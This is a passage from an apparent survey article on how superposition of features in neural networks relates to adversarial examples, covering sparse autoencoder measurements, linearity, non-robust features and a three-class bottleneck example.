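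The measurements also depend on the sparse autoencoder, since different training settings can produce different feature counts for the same network, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure for comparisons rather than as a literal count. Given the conflicting results, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples show a link between shared directions and vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

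### Linearity and non-robust features

The linear explanation shows how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to irrelevant inputs. Superposition helps explain those weights, which in the bottleneck task result from compressing features into too few dimensions. Linear networks can have many adversarial examples on this task when they have too few dimensions, but they have none when their class directions are orthogonal.

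Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to non-robust features in the data, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how the network stores a feature, so the same feature could be safe in one network and fragile in another. In their three-class example, x₃ is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2, and it is useful to an attacker only because of the network's geometry. This is closer to the "bugs" that Nakkiran constructed than to a misleading pattern in the data.

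Superposition could still explain why new networks learn from relabelled adversarial examples. In the three-class example, the perturbation towards class 1 raises both x₁, which is real evidence for class 1, and x₃, which interferes. A new network trained on many such perturbations could learn to associate x₁ with class 1 and apply this to clean inputs. Gorton and Lewis propose a similar explanation, in which perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. The bottleneck task would be a good way to test this because the experimenter knows which parts of each perturbation are real evidence and which only exploit an overlap.
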